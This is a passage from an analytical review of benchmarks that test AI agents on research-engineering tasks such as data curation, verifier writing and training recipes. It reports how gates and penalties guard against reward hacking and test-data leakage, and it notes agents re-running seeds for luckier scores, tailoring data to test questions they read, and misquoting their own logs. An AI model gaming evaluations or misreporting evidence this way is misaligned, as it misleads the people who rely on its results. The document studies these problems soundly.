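The published scores come instead from a second grading system, in which language models read the record of an agent's actions and rate how well it worked. They rate six qualities, whose initials spell TRACES: tools, repair, alternatives, coherence, evidence and scope. For recipe discovery, Wang and colleagues used these ratings to estimate the held-out result. They report a correlation of 0.979 between the estimates and the true results but don't give the number of runs behind it.

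Even if the estimates are that accurate, they are weak evidence of which agent writes better recipes. The true held-out results all fell between 0.626 and 0.715, so the recipes performed similarly. Wang and colleagues report that the penalty for reward hacking dominates the scores, so an agent could score higher than others by avoiding suspicious behaviour, even if its recipe were no better. The published scores also cover only two of the four episodes, one on mathematics and one on following instructions.

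### Verifier authoring: writing the judge

Solution-verifier authoring is close to reward design, since the finished program could serve as a reward function. In the version Wang and colleagues tested, the agent writes a function that takes a solution to a maths problem and labels it correct, incorrect or ill-posed (the problem itself has no proper answer). The outcome verifier runs the function over a collection of solutions and scores it on a part the agent hasn't seen.

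The score is a macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so an agent can't do well by ignoring a rare label. Suppose that of 1,000 solutions, 600 are correct, 350 are incorrect and 50 are ill-posed. A function that labels the first two groups perfectly but calls every ill-posed case "incorrect" is right 95% of the time. Its F1 scores are 1 for correct, 0.93 for incorrect and 0 for ill-posed, so its macro-F1 is 0.64.

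The function may call a language model, and the verifier reduces the score according to how many tokens that model writes per question. The reduction is logarithmic, so going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 lowers the score about as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000. Token use matters because a reinforcement-learning run may need the judge's verdict on millions of answers.

However, a judge that scores well on existing solutions may still be vulnerable to reward hacking. If it makes one kind of mistake on 1% of ordinary solutions, its macro-F1 will barely drop, but a model trained against it may learn to trigger that mistake nearly every time. Detecting this would require training a model with the agent's judge as the reward, which the task doesn't include.

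### Hard gates

An agent can get a high score without doing the work by copying the hidden test data into its submission. The verifier therefore includes a leakage check in the tasks where Wang and colleagues think this is likely. In data curation, the check limits how much of the hidden test text can reappear in the agent's training material. In deduplication, the pipeline must remove every copy of the evaluation data. In procurement, the check looks for spam or duplicated filler that pads out the corpus. Wang and colleagues describe all of these as hard gates, meaning that failing one voids the episode.

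The rule is this severe because a small deduction might leave cheating worthwhile. Suppose honest work scores 0.5 and using the test data scores 0.9. With a deduction of 0.2, an agent caught cheating still scores 0.7, more than it would for honest work. If being caught means a score of zero, cheating raises the expected score only when the chance of being caught is below 44%.

The descriptions of the gates don't entirely fit the descriptions of the scores. If a deduplication pipeline had to remove every leaked document or get zero, every submission that passed the gate would have a leak recall of 1, and including leak recall in the score would be pointless. Perhaps the gate covers exact copies and the recall also covers altered ones, but Wang and colleagues don't explain this. They also write that the procurement check "penalizes" filler, which sounds more like a deduction than a disqualification.

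Reworded test questions can slip past a check for reappearing text, just as they slip past n-gram decontamination. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a paper about supplying models with records of earlier reasoning, reports that after removing examples that shared a run of 13 tokens with the test questions, much of the remaining material was still very similar to them in meaning. The paper describes this as harmless because the purpose was to find related reasoning, which seems fair. A gate based on similarity of meaning would catch more rewording but could void legitimate work on the same subject.

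Gates can also void submissions that have no fault. In the determinism task, the agent must make a model server's outputs reproducible, and a gate voids submissions that break anything else. It triggered five times in 72 episodes, and Wang and colleagues could not confirm a real fault in any of those cases. They don't give comparable figures for the leakage gates, so the false-alarm rate of those gates is unknown.

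When a gate measures performance rather than cheating, a near miss scores the same as a complete failure. The speedrun task gives a score only to scripts that reach the target loss within a time limit. Some agents reached the loss but missed the limit by less than 13 seconds, and they got the same zero as agents that never completed a training run.

### From a floor to a ceiling

A held-out loss, an F1 and a running time have nothing in common as numbers. To put them on one scale, TRACES sets two reference results for each episode. The floor is what a trivial approach would achieve, such as a random guess or a default recipe, and the ceiling is the best result known to be attainable. The normalised score is

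score = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In an invented example, the default recipe gives a held-out loss of 3.40, the best known recipe gives 3.20 and the agent's recipe gives 3.28. The score is (3.28 − 3.40) / (3.20 − 3.40) = −0.12 / −0.20 = 0.6. The formula works whether higher or lower is better, because both differences change sign together.

The floor prevents credit for results that take no skill. In the earlier example of 100 documents with nearly identical labels, a scorer that always answers 4 has a mean absolute error of 0.02, which looks excellent, but it scores 0 when that constant answer is the floor.

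As on RE-Bench, equal gains in score take different amounts of work. In the loss example, lowering the loss from 3.40 to 3.38 earns 0.1, and so does lowering it from 3.22 to 3.20, although the last step is usually much harder.

The meaning of the score depends on the ceiling, which Wang and colleagues define as "an oracle or the strongest recorded solution". An oracle uses the hidden answers, so in deduplication it would be a pipeline that already knows which documents are copies. No engineer could be sure of matching it, because near copies and unusual originals can look alike. The strongest recorded solution is achievable, because a person or an agent has produced it, but someone may later beat it.

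The choice can change a score substantially. If the ceiling in the loss example were an ideal result of 3.00 instead of a recorded 3.20, the same agent would score 0.3 instead of 0.6. Wang and colleagues don't give the floors or ceilings for the language-model tasks. They also don't say which ceilings are oracles or who produced the recorded solutions. Readers can still compare two agents on the same task, but they can't tell how good either one is in absolute terms.

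The rescaling may not apply to every score. Wang and colleagues write that every outcome score runs from 0 for a trivial baseline to 1 for the best attainable result, but they describe the solution-selection scores as the share of correct verdicts. An agent choosing at random between two candidates would then score 0.5 rather than 0, so an average over several tasks could mix scores with different zero points.

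### No human attempts

Wang and colleagues report no attempt by a human engineer at any of the language-model tasks. Human skill may be reflected indirectly, in a ceiling based on an engineer's solution or a baseline recipe that an expert tuned. In their list of the problems from which they developed TRACES, they set "expert-tuned baselines at matched compute" as the standard for a new training recipe, but they don't report who tuned the baseline in the recipe task, or how.

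Nobody has published human expert attempts at these tasks like the ones Wijk and colleagues collected for RE-Bench. If an agent scores 0.5 on quality filtering, we don't know whether a competent engineer with the same budget would score 0.3 or 0.9.

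## TRACES: what agents scored and what changed the scores

Wang and colleagues tested six models in six harnesses on the 11 language-model tasks in TRACES. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Apodex's Apodex-1.0, and three from Chinese developers (Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Four of the harnesses, OpenHands, A-Evolve, DeerFlow and Apodex's ApodexHarness, work with any model, so all six models ran on them where possible. Claude Code ran only with Opus 4.8, and Codex only with GPT-5.6 Sol.

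The averages cover only seven tasks, which met three criteria: results from all four general harnesses, no cluster of scores near zero, and reasonably consistent results from run to run. Although these criteria were set before the experiments, dropping tasks on which agents score near zero still raises the average.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest mean score on the seven tasks, 0.588, followed by Opus 4.8 at 0.575, Kimi K3 at 0.553, GLM-5.2 at 0.516, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 0.478 and Apodex-1.0, the lowest, at 0.459. On the four general harnesses alone, which every model used, GPT-5.6 Sol's mean was 0.595 and Opus 4.8's was 0.573.

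### Scores by task

The table gives each leading model's average score across the four general harnesses and the best score any model reached with any harness. The means exclude the last four tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution selection and ranking | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Recipe discovery | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Operator alignment | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
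| Verifier authoring | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Procurement | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Quality filtering | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Deduplication and decontamination | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Inference determinism repair | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Software-agent training | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Benchmark construction | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Pretraining speedrun | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

With all 11 tasks included, GPT-5.6 Sol's mean falls to about 0.45 and Opus 4.8's to about 0.41. Some of the low scores on the last four tasks reflect technical faults. In determinism repair, for example, only eight of the 23 zeros came from runs that finished properly and fixed nothing.

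Each model's best score falls between 0.776 and 0.95. Wang and colleagues take this narrow range as a sign that the models differ more in consistency than in peak ability. A simpler explanation is that these scores come from the easiest tasks. Five of the six are from solution selection, where guessing between two candidates would be right half the time, and the sixth, DeepSeek's, is from recipe discovery.

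The high recipe scores are the estimates described earlier. They depend mostly on the penalty for reward hacking and all fall between 0.70 and 0.82, so they don't show that agents are good at designing reinforcement learning.

In filtering, the agents differed mainly in whether their submissions ran. Of the 26 pairings of a model with a harness, 16 scored zero on at least one of the two episodes, usually because the scorer failed a hard gate. The other ten scored between 0.35 and 0.53. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored zero with three of the four harnesses, but with A-Evolve it scored about 0.49 on the one episode that worked, close to the best models. These failures also affect the overall ranking, since without the filtering task Kimi K3 would average 0.61 and move just ahead of Opus 4.8.

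The agents averaged only 0.30 on deduplication, which is surprising because the standard methods are well documented and the agents could certainly write the code. Apodex-1.0 did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Perhaps the agents chose poor thresholds or missed altered copies of the test data. The verifier's list of duplicates may also reflect judgments that no one could reliably guess. Wang and colleagues publish only the combined score for this task. Separate figures for duplicates found, leaks found and good documents lost would help to tell these explanations apart.

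### What a mean of 0.59 says about engineers

No engineer attempted the tasks, so the mean score of 0.59 doesn't show how much of a research engineer's work agents can do or how good they are compared with one. For instance, if the deduplication labels are partly arbitrary, a skilled engineer might also score 0.30 on that task, which would mean the agents already match people on it.

The mean also depends on which tasks it includes, and choosing between two code fixes counts as much as building a deduplication pipeline. On the three data tasks alone (procurement, filtering and deduplication), GPT-5.6 Sol averages 0.42 and Opus 4.8 averages 0.40.

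Agents running mid-2026 models usually beat a trivial baseline on these seven tasks, but on the data tasks they stayed well below the level set as attainable in the verifiers. Their filtering work was also often unusable.

### How much the harness matters

Here are the means on the same seven tasks for the two models that ran on five harnesses each:

| Harness | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
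| ApodexHarness | 0.611 | 0.592 |
| Claude Code | 0.583 | – |
| OpenHands | 0.578 | 0.560 |
| A-Evolve | 0.569 | 0.648 |
| DeerFlow | 0.534 | 0.580 |
| Codex | – | 0.559 |

ApodexHarness is the best harness for Opus 4.8, while A-Evolve is the best for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang and colleagues conclude from such reversals that no harness is best for every model, which is probably true, but this reversal comes almost entirely from one task, verifier authoring. On that task, Opus 4.8 scored 0.625 with ApodexHarness and 0.341 with A-Evolve, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.416 with ApodexHarness and 0.740 with A-Evolve. Averaged over the other six tasks, the two harnesses are within about 0.01 of each other for both models.

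The lowest rankings in the GPT-5.6 Sol column are just as fragile. Codex got zero on three of the six procurement episodes because its rapid requests used up a limit that also covered its calls to the model. It averaged 0.589 on the other three. If it had averaged the same across all six, its overall mean would be 0.60 and it would rank second instead of last. OpenHands got zero on one of its two filtering episodes. If it had matched its score on the other, its mean would be 0.59.

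DeerFlow's weakness has a clearer cause. It tended to describe a plan and stop before carrying it out, much like the general-purpose harnesses in the MLE-bench experiments.

The four general harnesses score between 0.503 and 0.548 when averaged over all six models, while the models range from 0.459 to 0.595. The choice of model therefore matters about three times as much on average, though a harness can make a large difference on a single task.

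*Veritas* (2026), a paper on agents that write verifiers, reports larger harness effects. With the same model throughout, a measure of verifier quality ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 across harnesses on one benchmark. Harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so *VerifierBench* (2026) treats comparisons across them as comparisons of whole configurations and runs its main test of 19 models in a single harness.

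Apodex has an interest in these results because it built the benchmark, one of the models and one of the harnesses. Its model came last, which makes deliberate bias less likely, and its harness led the six-model average by only 0.004. A more plausible worry is that engineers who build both the tasks and a harness can fix problems between the two more easily than they can for other companies' harnesses. Outside teams can submit their own systems, but Apodex connects them to the benchmark in collaboration with those teams (Apodex, 2026). Independent runs of the same harnesses would be more convincing.

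### Written guidance and a review before submission

Wang and colleagues then tried two ways of helping the agents on procurement and filtering. In the first, the agent received a written general procedure for that type of problem at the start, with no test items or answers. In the second, the same model reviewed the work shortly before submission. The reviewer saw the task description and the record of the work, but not the hidden answers or the score, and listed problems for the agent to fix.

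| Task | Model and harness | Unaided | Guidance | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 0.563 | 0.518 | – |
| Procurement | Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 0.442 | 0.557 | 0.507 |
| Procurement | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenHands | 0.534 | 0.730 | 0.659 |
| Filtering | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 0.485 | 0.441 | – |
| Filtering | Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 0.446 | 0.488 | 0.460 |
| Filtering | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenHands | 0.215 | 0.542 | 0.523 |

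Guidance and review both raised every OpenHands score, and guidance always helped more than review. The review was tested only with OpenHands, whose open-source code let the researchers add it.

About two thirds of the largest gain, from 0.215 to 0.542 on filtering, could come from avoiding a single zero, without any improvement in how well the scorer judges text. The unaided score is the average of one zero and one episode at about 0.43, so scoring 0.43 on both episodes would produce that much of the gain. The review brought nearly the same benefit, which would make sense if the failed submission had a packaging problem that a checklist or a second look could catch.

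The procurement gains are better evidence that guidance improves the work itself, because they cover six episodes and the unaided agent was not failing outright. The reviewer often pointed out incomplete estimates and poor measurements of the overlap between sources, both of which the hidden verifier also penalises.

With guidance, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code scored about 0.04 lower on both tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that Claude Code already did well enough that general advice could help less, or that it passed less of the advice on to the model. Guidance raised Opus 4.8 in OpenHands to roughly the level of Claude Code without guidance, which fits the first explanation.

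*Veritas* reports a similar pattern. On two benchmarks, its add-on raised Codex's scores by 0.06 and 0.04 but lowered Claude Code's by 0.04 and 0.03. On two others, where Claude Code had often failed to deliver a verifier, the add-on raised Claude Code's scores by more than 0.3. Extra help seems to be most valuable where an agent would otherwise submit nothing usable.

The smaller changes in the TRACES experiment could easily be noise, since there was only one run per episode. The OpenHands prompts also differed in other ways between the unaided and assisted runs, so the added help may not be the only cause of any gain.

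### Scoring the process and repairing it

The process score described earlier, called HDS6, divides the six TRACES qualities into 25 narrower ones, each with a task-specific scale from 0 to 2. In determinism repair, for example, an agent gets 0 for grounding its claims if it names a cause without any supporting test result, and 2 only if it supports every important claim with a specific test result. One language model proposes a rating and cites the steps behind it, a second argues for a different rating, and a third settles any disagreement. None of the three is given the outcome, the agent's identity or its private reasoning.

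Wang and colleagues compared these ratings with the outcome scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the runs in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.46 over 62 runs on the data tasks and 0.65 over 114 runs on the training and systems tasks. If both measures were roughly normally distributed, the better-rated run would also have the better outcome score in about two-thirds of pairs of data runs and nearly three-quarters of pairs of training and systems runs.

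These figures pool several tasks, so part of the correlation may reflect easy tasks having high scores of both kinds. Within single tasks, the typical correlation was still about 0.5. The training figure may be partly circular, because the published recipe scores are themselves estimates based on HDS6. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the 114 runs include any from that task.

They also used HDS6 to try to improve the agents' work. When a run scored below 3 out of 4, they turned its low ratings into a note that named the faulty steps and how to correct them, then ran the agent again with the note in its prompt. Claude Sonnet 5's second procurement attempt, in which it finally applied capture-recapture, was one of these reruns. Across 434 reruns, including those on the biomedical tasks, the average outcome rose by 0.155. Scores improved in 204 cases and fell in 86.

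The gains varied widely between tasks. Solution selection improved by 0.365, while verifier authoring improved by only 0.048. (The paper labels solution selection "solution_verifier", which is easy to confuse with verifier authoring.) Deduplication scores rose by 0.040, with 26 runs improving and 20 getting worse. An agent can't learn from a note on its methods which documents the verifier counts as duplicates. Filtering scores fell by 0.077, but there were only 15 runs, of which four improved and five got worse.

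Even the large gain in solution selection may have little to do with the notes. The experiment included only runs with poor process scores, and some of those agents would have done better on a second try anyway. Agents averaged about 0.78 on this task in the main comparison. If the selected runs had been right 40% of the time through bad luck, repeating them would add about 0.38 on average, as much as the notes appeared to add. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group repeating the same runs without notes, which would have shown how much the notes contributed.

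## Curation-Bench: agents choosing training data

Curation-Bench, which appeared in June 2026, trains a model on the agent's data, unlike the filtering and deduplication tasks in TRACES. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents choose a small training set from a large pool, trained a target model on it, showed the agents the scores and let them try again.

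Most of the experiments involve vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Kang and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for pretraining mixtures, code or mathematics.

### How a policy earns its score

A task starts with an initial model M0, a pool of candidate examples and a budget of B examples. The agent writes a data policy, π, which is a script that turns the pool into a training set of at most B examples. The benchmark's software trains M0 on that set with a fixed procedure T, then runs a fixed suite of tests E on the result. The policy's score is

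S(π) = E(T(M0, π(pool)))

Curation-Bench, like DataComp-LM, keeps M0, T and E fixed. DataComp-LM entrants submitted only a finished dataset, whereas Curation-Bench records every script, dataset and score along the way, so researchers can see how the agent searched.

The agent works in a terminal. It can read the pool, the logs of its earlier attempts, and a starter script that selects examples at random, but it may not change the training code or the tests. After each attempt, it sees its score on each test and the average. A session usually has ten attempts, and the best one counts. Because the agent picks its best attempt using the same tests that produce its final score, that score is somewhat inflated.

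Before each training run, the software checks the dataset for leaked test questions. It ignores capitalization and punctuation when looking for exact copies of the tests' questions and answers, and for near copies, which share at least 80% of their eight-word sequences. It blocks the dataset if, for any test, the rate of exact copies reaches 10% or the rate of near copies reaches 20%. At half those rates, the agent gets a warning but can go ahead.

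This hard gate is lenient, because a dataset with 9% exact copies would pass and the audit doesn't compare images at all. The risk of leakage is modest when agents can only select examples from a public pool, since a random draw would include some of the same leaked examples. The risk grows when agents may write new examples, as they do in a later experiment.

### Choosing 10,000 examples from 665,000

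The pool in the main experiment is LLaVA-665K, a public collection of about 665,000 conversations, most of them about an image. Agents chose 10,000 conversations, or 1.5% of the pool, to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The score is an average over eight tests of skills such as reading text in pictures, answering exam questions and not describing things that aren't there.

Each agent had three sessions with a minimal prompt that explained the task but suggested no methods.

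| How the examples were chosen | Average score | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.8 | 0% |
| Random (mean of 10 draws) | 31.9 | 37% |
| D4 | 32.0 | 39% |
| DSIR | 32.5 | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands | 32.8 | 48% |
| ARDS | 33.2 | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B in OpenHands | 33.2 | 53% |
| ICONS | 33.3 | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 33.3 | 54% |
| LESS | 33.6 | 58% |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 33.7 | 59% |
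| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 | 100% |

The last column is the part of the improvement from training on everything that a small set recovers. For Claude Code, it is

(33.7 − 28.8) / (37.1 − 28.8) = 4.9 / 8.3 = 59%

This is the floor-and-ceiling formula from TRACES, with the model before training as the floor. That choice raises scores, because 10,000 random examples already recover 37% of the gap. If random selection were the floor, Claude Code's share would be 1.8 / 5.2, or 35%.

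Claude Code's lead over ICONS and ARDS, two published methods for selecting vision-language data, is less secure than it looks in the table. Kang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples at random from the larger selection that each method's creators had released, instead of running the method to select 10,000 itself. Either method might have done better if they had used it to rank the examples and kept the top 10,000.

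LESS is a fairer comparison. It estimates how much each candidate example would improve the model on the target tests, and the team implemented it specifically for this task. It scored 33.6, practically the same as Claude Code, and choosing the examples took about as much computing as ten agent iterations. The agent therefore matched a strong specialised technique with a similar amount of computing and no advice about methods.

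The agents' scores are too close together to rank them. Claude Code scored 34.2 with Sonnet 4.6, higher than with Opus 4.7, a more expensive model. The reported average of 33.7 for Opus 4.7 also doesn't fit its published range of 32.5 to 34.0, because three sessions in that range, one of them at 32.5, could average at most 33.5.

Agents gain less from careful selection when they can keep more data. Codex's lead over random selection fell from 1.4 points with 10,000 examples to 0.7 with 20,000 and 0.6 with 50,000. Claude Code led by only 0.4 points on each of two newer target models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and by the same margin when LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on a different pool. On the main task, the scores of random selections typically differ from their mean by 0.3 points, so a lead of 0.4 could be mostly luck.

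The clearest success came in a smaller experiment on pretraining. Claude Code filtered a pool of 8.77 million image-caption pairs to train a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, from scratch. Each training run processes 12.8 million pairs, repeating them as needed. Averaged over 38 tasks, the model scored 0.134 with the whole pool, 0.125 with a random half and 0.147 with the best standard filter, which keeps the 30% of pairs that an existing CLIP model scores as the closest matches. With Claude Code's filter, it scored 0.166. That lead of 0.019 is several times the variation between runs (0.003 to 0.004), although the standard filter is a simple one from 2023.

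### Ten steps of one search

A published Claude Code session shows how the agent used its ten iterations on the main task. LLaVA-665K combines six sources. COCO (conversations about everyday photographs) makes up 55% of the pool, and TextVQA (photographs containing writing) makes up 3%. The others are VG and GQA (questions about scenes), OCR-VQA (book covers) and conversations without images. A random draw had scored 32.38 before the agent began.

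| Iteration | Policy | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balance the sources, add OCR, drop text-only | 33.06 | Keep |
| 2 | Balance the sources, prefer the longest answers | 32.88 | Discard |
| 3 | Balance the sources, restore 500 text-only | 32.06 | Discard |
| 4 | 2,000 from each of the five image sources | 33.23 | Keep |
| 5 | More VG and GQA, less COCO and OCR | 32.56 | Discard |
| 6 | 2,500 COCO, 1,875 from each of the others | 33.63 | Keep |
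| 7 | 3,000 COCO, 1,750 from each of the others | 32.95 | Discard |
| 8 | 2,000 COCO, 2,250 each of OCR and TextVQA | 33.70 | Keep |
| 9 | 1,500 COCO, much more OCR and VG | 33.02 | Discard |
| 10 | 2,000 COCO, 2,250 each of GQA and TextVQA | 33.74 | Keep |

The agent's main idea, which it had at the start, was to stop sampling the sources in proportion to their size. After that, it changed only how many examples came from each source, except in iteration 2. It never looked for the most useful examples within a source. Its last two improvements together added 0.11 points.

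Kang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each iteration by whether the agent tried a new family of policy, based its choice on concrete evidence ("grounded"), improved the score ("effective") or made a weakly justified local change ("shallow"). Two of these ten iterations tried a new family and five were shallow, compared with 27% and 47% of iterations across all of Claude Code's sessions with the minimal prompt. The team treats the labels as a diagnostic aid rather than ground truth, which seems wise because the labeller is the same model as the agent.

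Fewer than ten of the agents' more than 500 iterations crashed, excluding crashes caused by outside incidents, and Kang and colleagues call execution "effectively solved" on their project page. They see the agents' weakness in research. Agents wrote that they would "increase diversity" or remove poor examples, then made whatever version of the change was easiest to code.

Noise makes small adjustments even less useful. In another session, Claude Code reran one of its policies with a different random seed, and the score fell from 33.12 to 32.32. In nine of the ten iterations in the table, the score differed from the previous best by less than this 0.80-point drop, so the agent may have learned very little about whether 2,500 COCO examples are better than 3,000. Codex spent three of the ten iterations in its published session trying new seeds, which can raise the score without improving the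 policy.

Kang and colleagues accept that the agents' caution is rational over a short session. With only ten attempts, editing a policy that already works is more likely to bring a small gain than writing a complicated new one. But they object that such edits can't take an agent beyond the limits of its first idea. They changed the instructions to test whether another approach would work better.

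### Four kinds of guidance

Claude Code repeated the main task with four kinds of guidance, two optional and two binding. The percentages in the table are shares of iterations.

| Guidance | What the agent received | Mean | Best | New family | Grounded | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The minimal prompt | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 57% | 47% |
| Data strategies | An optional list of policy families | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 51% | 46% |
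| Research papers | Optional recipes from published papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 70% | 37% |
| Self-research | An order to justify each change with evidence | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 91% | 9% |
| Adapt papers | An order to turn a published method into code each time | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 100% | 0% |

The optional guidance changed the agent's plans more than its policies. With the list of strategies, it tried more families of strategies, but its best policy was still a mixture of sources, this time with only 8,000 examples. Claude Code had compiled the recipes from papers before the experiment, but the agent still tended to choose something easier to implement.

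Self-research, which required the agent to write down an observation, a hypothesis and the expected effect before each change, lowered the mean by 0.8 points. In one published note, the agent proposed moving 200 examples from OCR-VQA to COCO and predicted an improvement of 0.1 to 0.3 points. One training run can't test a prediction that small, because changing the seed can shift the score by 0.8 points.

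The evidence in the note was also unreliable. The agent was trying to explain why the model's score on MMMU, a test of college-level exam questions, had fallen in earlier runs. It gave one of those scores as 26.0, but its log had 28.7. Requiring an agent to cite evidence for every change doesn't ensure that the evidence is correct, and it may encourage the agent to find explanations for random variation.

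The adapt-papers condition went further by requiring the agent to read several recipes in full, choose one for each iteration, turn it into a working policy and rotate among categories of method. It also gave the agent a list of overused, low-effort strategies to avoid. This condition produced the highest mean score and by far the best single score.

However, the mean rose by only 0.3 points, and the sessions varied a lot, from 32.6, about the same as the best of ten random draws, to 34.9. Codex's score also rose with the same guidance, from 33.5 to 34.3, and fell to 33.0 with self-research, which makes it less likely that the pattern was an accident of Claude Code's sessions.

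Even if the effect is real, the experiment can't show what caused it because, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, each binding condition combines several changes. The papers may have contributed useful knowledge, or the agent may have benefited from a ban on its usual methods. A condition that required a new family every time, without supplying any papers, would help separate these explanations.

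### How the best policy works

In the best session, Claude Code first adapted five published methods, including several kinds of deduplication and a filter in which a language model rated the examples. All five scored between 31.5 and 32.0, below the 32.2 from random selection.

On the sixth attempt, the agent adapted EL2N, a method that uses a model's prediction errors early in training to find the examples most worth learning from. It used a simpler measure, the model's loss on each of 50,000 candidate conversations before any fine-tuning. A low loss means the model already predicts the text well, so training on it would teach little. The agent kept the 10,000 conversations with the highest loss, and the score jumped to 33.7.

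A high loss can also mean that the text is junk. If an answer is garbled or belongs to a different picture, even a capable model will predict it badly, and training on it will do harm. The agent's scores had fallen on a test of open-ended conversation and on one of reading text, and it suspected that such examples were the cause. It tried keeping only examples of moderate difficulty, but this brought the score back down to 32.0.

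The policy that worked used two losses. The total loss covers the whole conversation, while the assistant loss covers only the answers. The agent favored examples with a high total loss but removed the 5% with the highest assistant loss, which were likely to include incoherent answers. This kept difficult conversations whose answers still made sense. The policy scored 34.9, and its score on the conversation test rose from 32.7 to 40.4, which accounts for most of the gain over the unfiltered version.

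The agent cited a paper on ShareGPT4V for the noise filter. That paper is about training on better image captions, and the agent connected it to the filter only loosely, reasoning that captions should be good, so incoherent answers should be removed. The agent seems to have come up with the loss split on its own, or at least not to have copied it from the recipe it named.

Kang and colleagues emphasise that the policy beat ICONS and ARDS with one-tenth of the data. It scored 34.9, while ICONS and ARDS scored 34.5 and 34.1 with 100,000 examples. But the 34.9 came from one training run, the highest-scoring in all the sessions with this guidance, and its lead of 0.4 over ICONS is smaller than the effect of changing a seed. More runs of the winning policy with new seeds would show how much of the lead is due to chance.

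Using less data doesn't reduce computing by the same proportion, either. Running a model over an example takes very roughly a third as much computing as training on it, so scoring 50,000 candidates takes more than training on the chosen 10,000. The agent also needed nine training runs to find the policy. This extra computing makes sense if engineers can reuse the selected data or the policy many times.

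### Longer searches and rewritten examples

When Kang and colleagues extended sessions from 10 to 50 iterations, the average score kept improving. With the minimal prompt, it rose gradually. With the adapt-papers guidance, the agent found its best score in the first ten iterations, and the extra iterations mainly helped weaker sessions catch up. Some improvement is inevitable with more iterations because only the best attempt in each session counts.

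In another version of the task, agents could rewrite examples as well as select them. The agent read the target model's wrong answers, identified a weakness, chose relevant training examples and had a separate vision-language model rewrite them. With Qwen3.5-9B as the rewriter, the score was 34.1 after 10 iterations and 34.7 after 20. A baseline that rewrote examples with fixed templates scored 32.6.

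Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller rewriter, reached only 33.4 in ten iterations, and Gemma3-4B reached 32.8. The agent was the same in each case, so the best result is partly due to the rewriter, which can add its own knowledge to the examples. The lenient audit also matters most here, because the agent had seen test questions and their correct answers. The rules forbade copying or paraphrasing them, but the audit would miss most paraphrases.

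All of these searches are slow because every policy needs its own training run. *CurateEvo* (July 2026) keeps the feedback from training. Its agent studies the target model's failures, rewrites the selection code to cover them, and then trims the data to reduce training compute. *MetaCurate* (2026) describes a search that needs less compute because it scores candidate filters by their agreement with a judge on a fixed set of comparisons. This is similar to grading a filter against stored labels, as in TRACES, but the researchers then trained coding models on the selected data to check whether the labels were any good. Their filter had the best average of the methods they compared on both data pools.

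### Hugging Face's search over a larger pool

Curation-Bench did not test human engineers over the same ten iterations. An August 2026 experiment comes a little closer to a comparison with people, because an experienced team produced its baseline. In *Autoresearch for Data*, Drugov, Niklaus and colleagues (2026) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gave an agent up to 11,000 H100-hours to improve the training data for a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model.

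The agent was Claude Code with Opus 5, a newer model than any in the Curation-Bench experiments. It started with FineVision, the company's pool of 24.2 million examples from 185 sources. Five researchers had spent months building the pool and looking for a good mixture. After more than 200,000 H100-hours of experiments, the best mixture they had found was all the sources shuffled together.

The agent could filter examples, change their proportions, repeat them, divide training into stages, import other datasets, and have another model write new questions about images. Each training run took about 38 hours, so a fresh session of the agent started when a run finished, read the logbook left by earlier sessions, and planned the next experiment. The agent completed 19 runs. The best run raised the average score over ten tests from 58.8% to 62.8% and beat the baseline on every test.

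This is a larger gain over a human-built baseline than Claude Code achieved over ICONS, although the two scales aren't comparable. The agent also had the advantage of the Hugging Face team's earlier work, including the pool itself and ratings of how well each example's text matched its image. The run the agent considered its best kept only the two thirds of each image source with the highest ratings.

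However, a different run was best by the company's measure. The team had deliberately not told the agent how to combine the test scores, and the agent changed its method several times. Some changes were improvements, such as averaging several checkpoints after it found that ScienceQA scores varied between checkpoints of the same run about five times as much as sampling error would explain. That is better statistical practice than Codex's search for a lucky seed. But an engineer who keeps changing the measure during a project can end up favouring a result that happens to suit the latest version.

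The agent's most useful discovery was a fault in the grading. For three days, it investigated why its models did badly on ScienceQA, a test of school science, and ran experiments with shorter training answers. It then read the grading code. The grader accepted the letter B followed by an explanation on the same line, but rejected it if the explanation came after a blank line. Fixing the grader raised one of the agent's best runs from 64.6%, well behind the baseline, to 77.6%, slightly ahead of it.

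Access to the tests also let the agent tailor the training data to them. It read all 2,114 questions in one part of a test called MME, found that 83.5% were about recognising particular people, places, artworks or text, and cut back on general questions about images in the training data. An engineer might do the same, but a gain made this way may not carry over to other tests. Drugov and colleagues did not check this with a separate set of tests.

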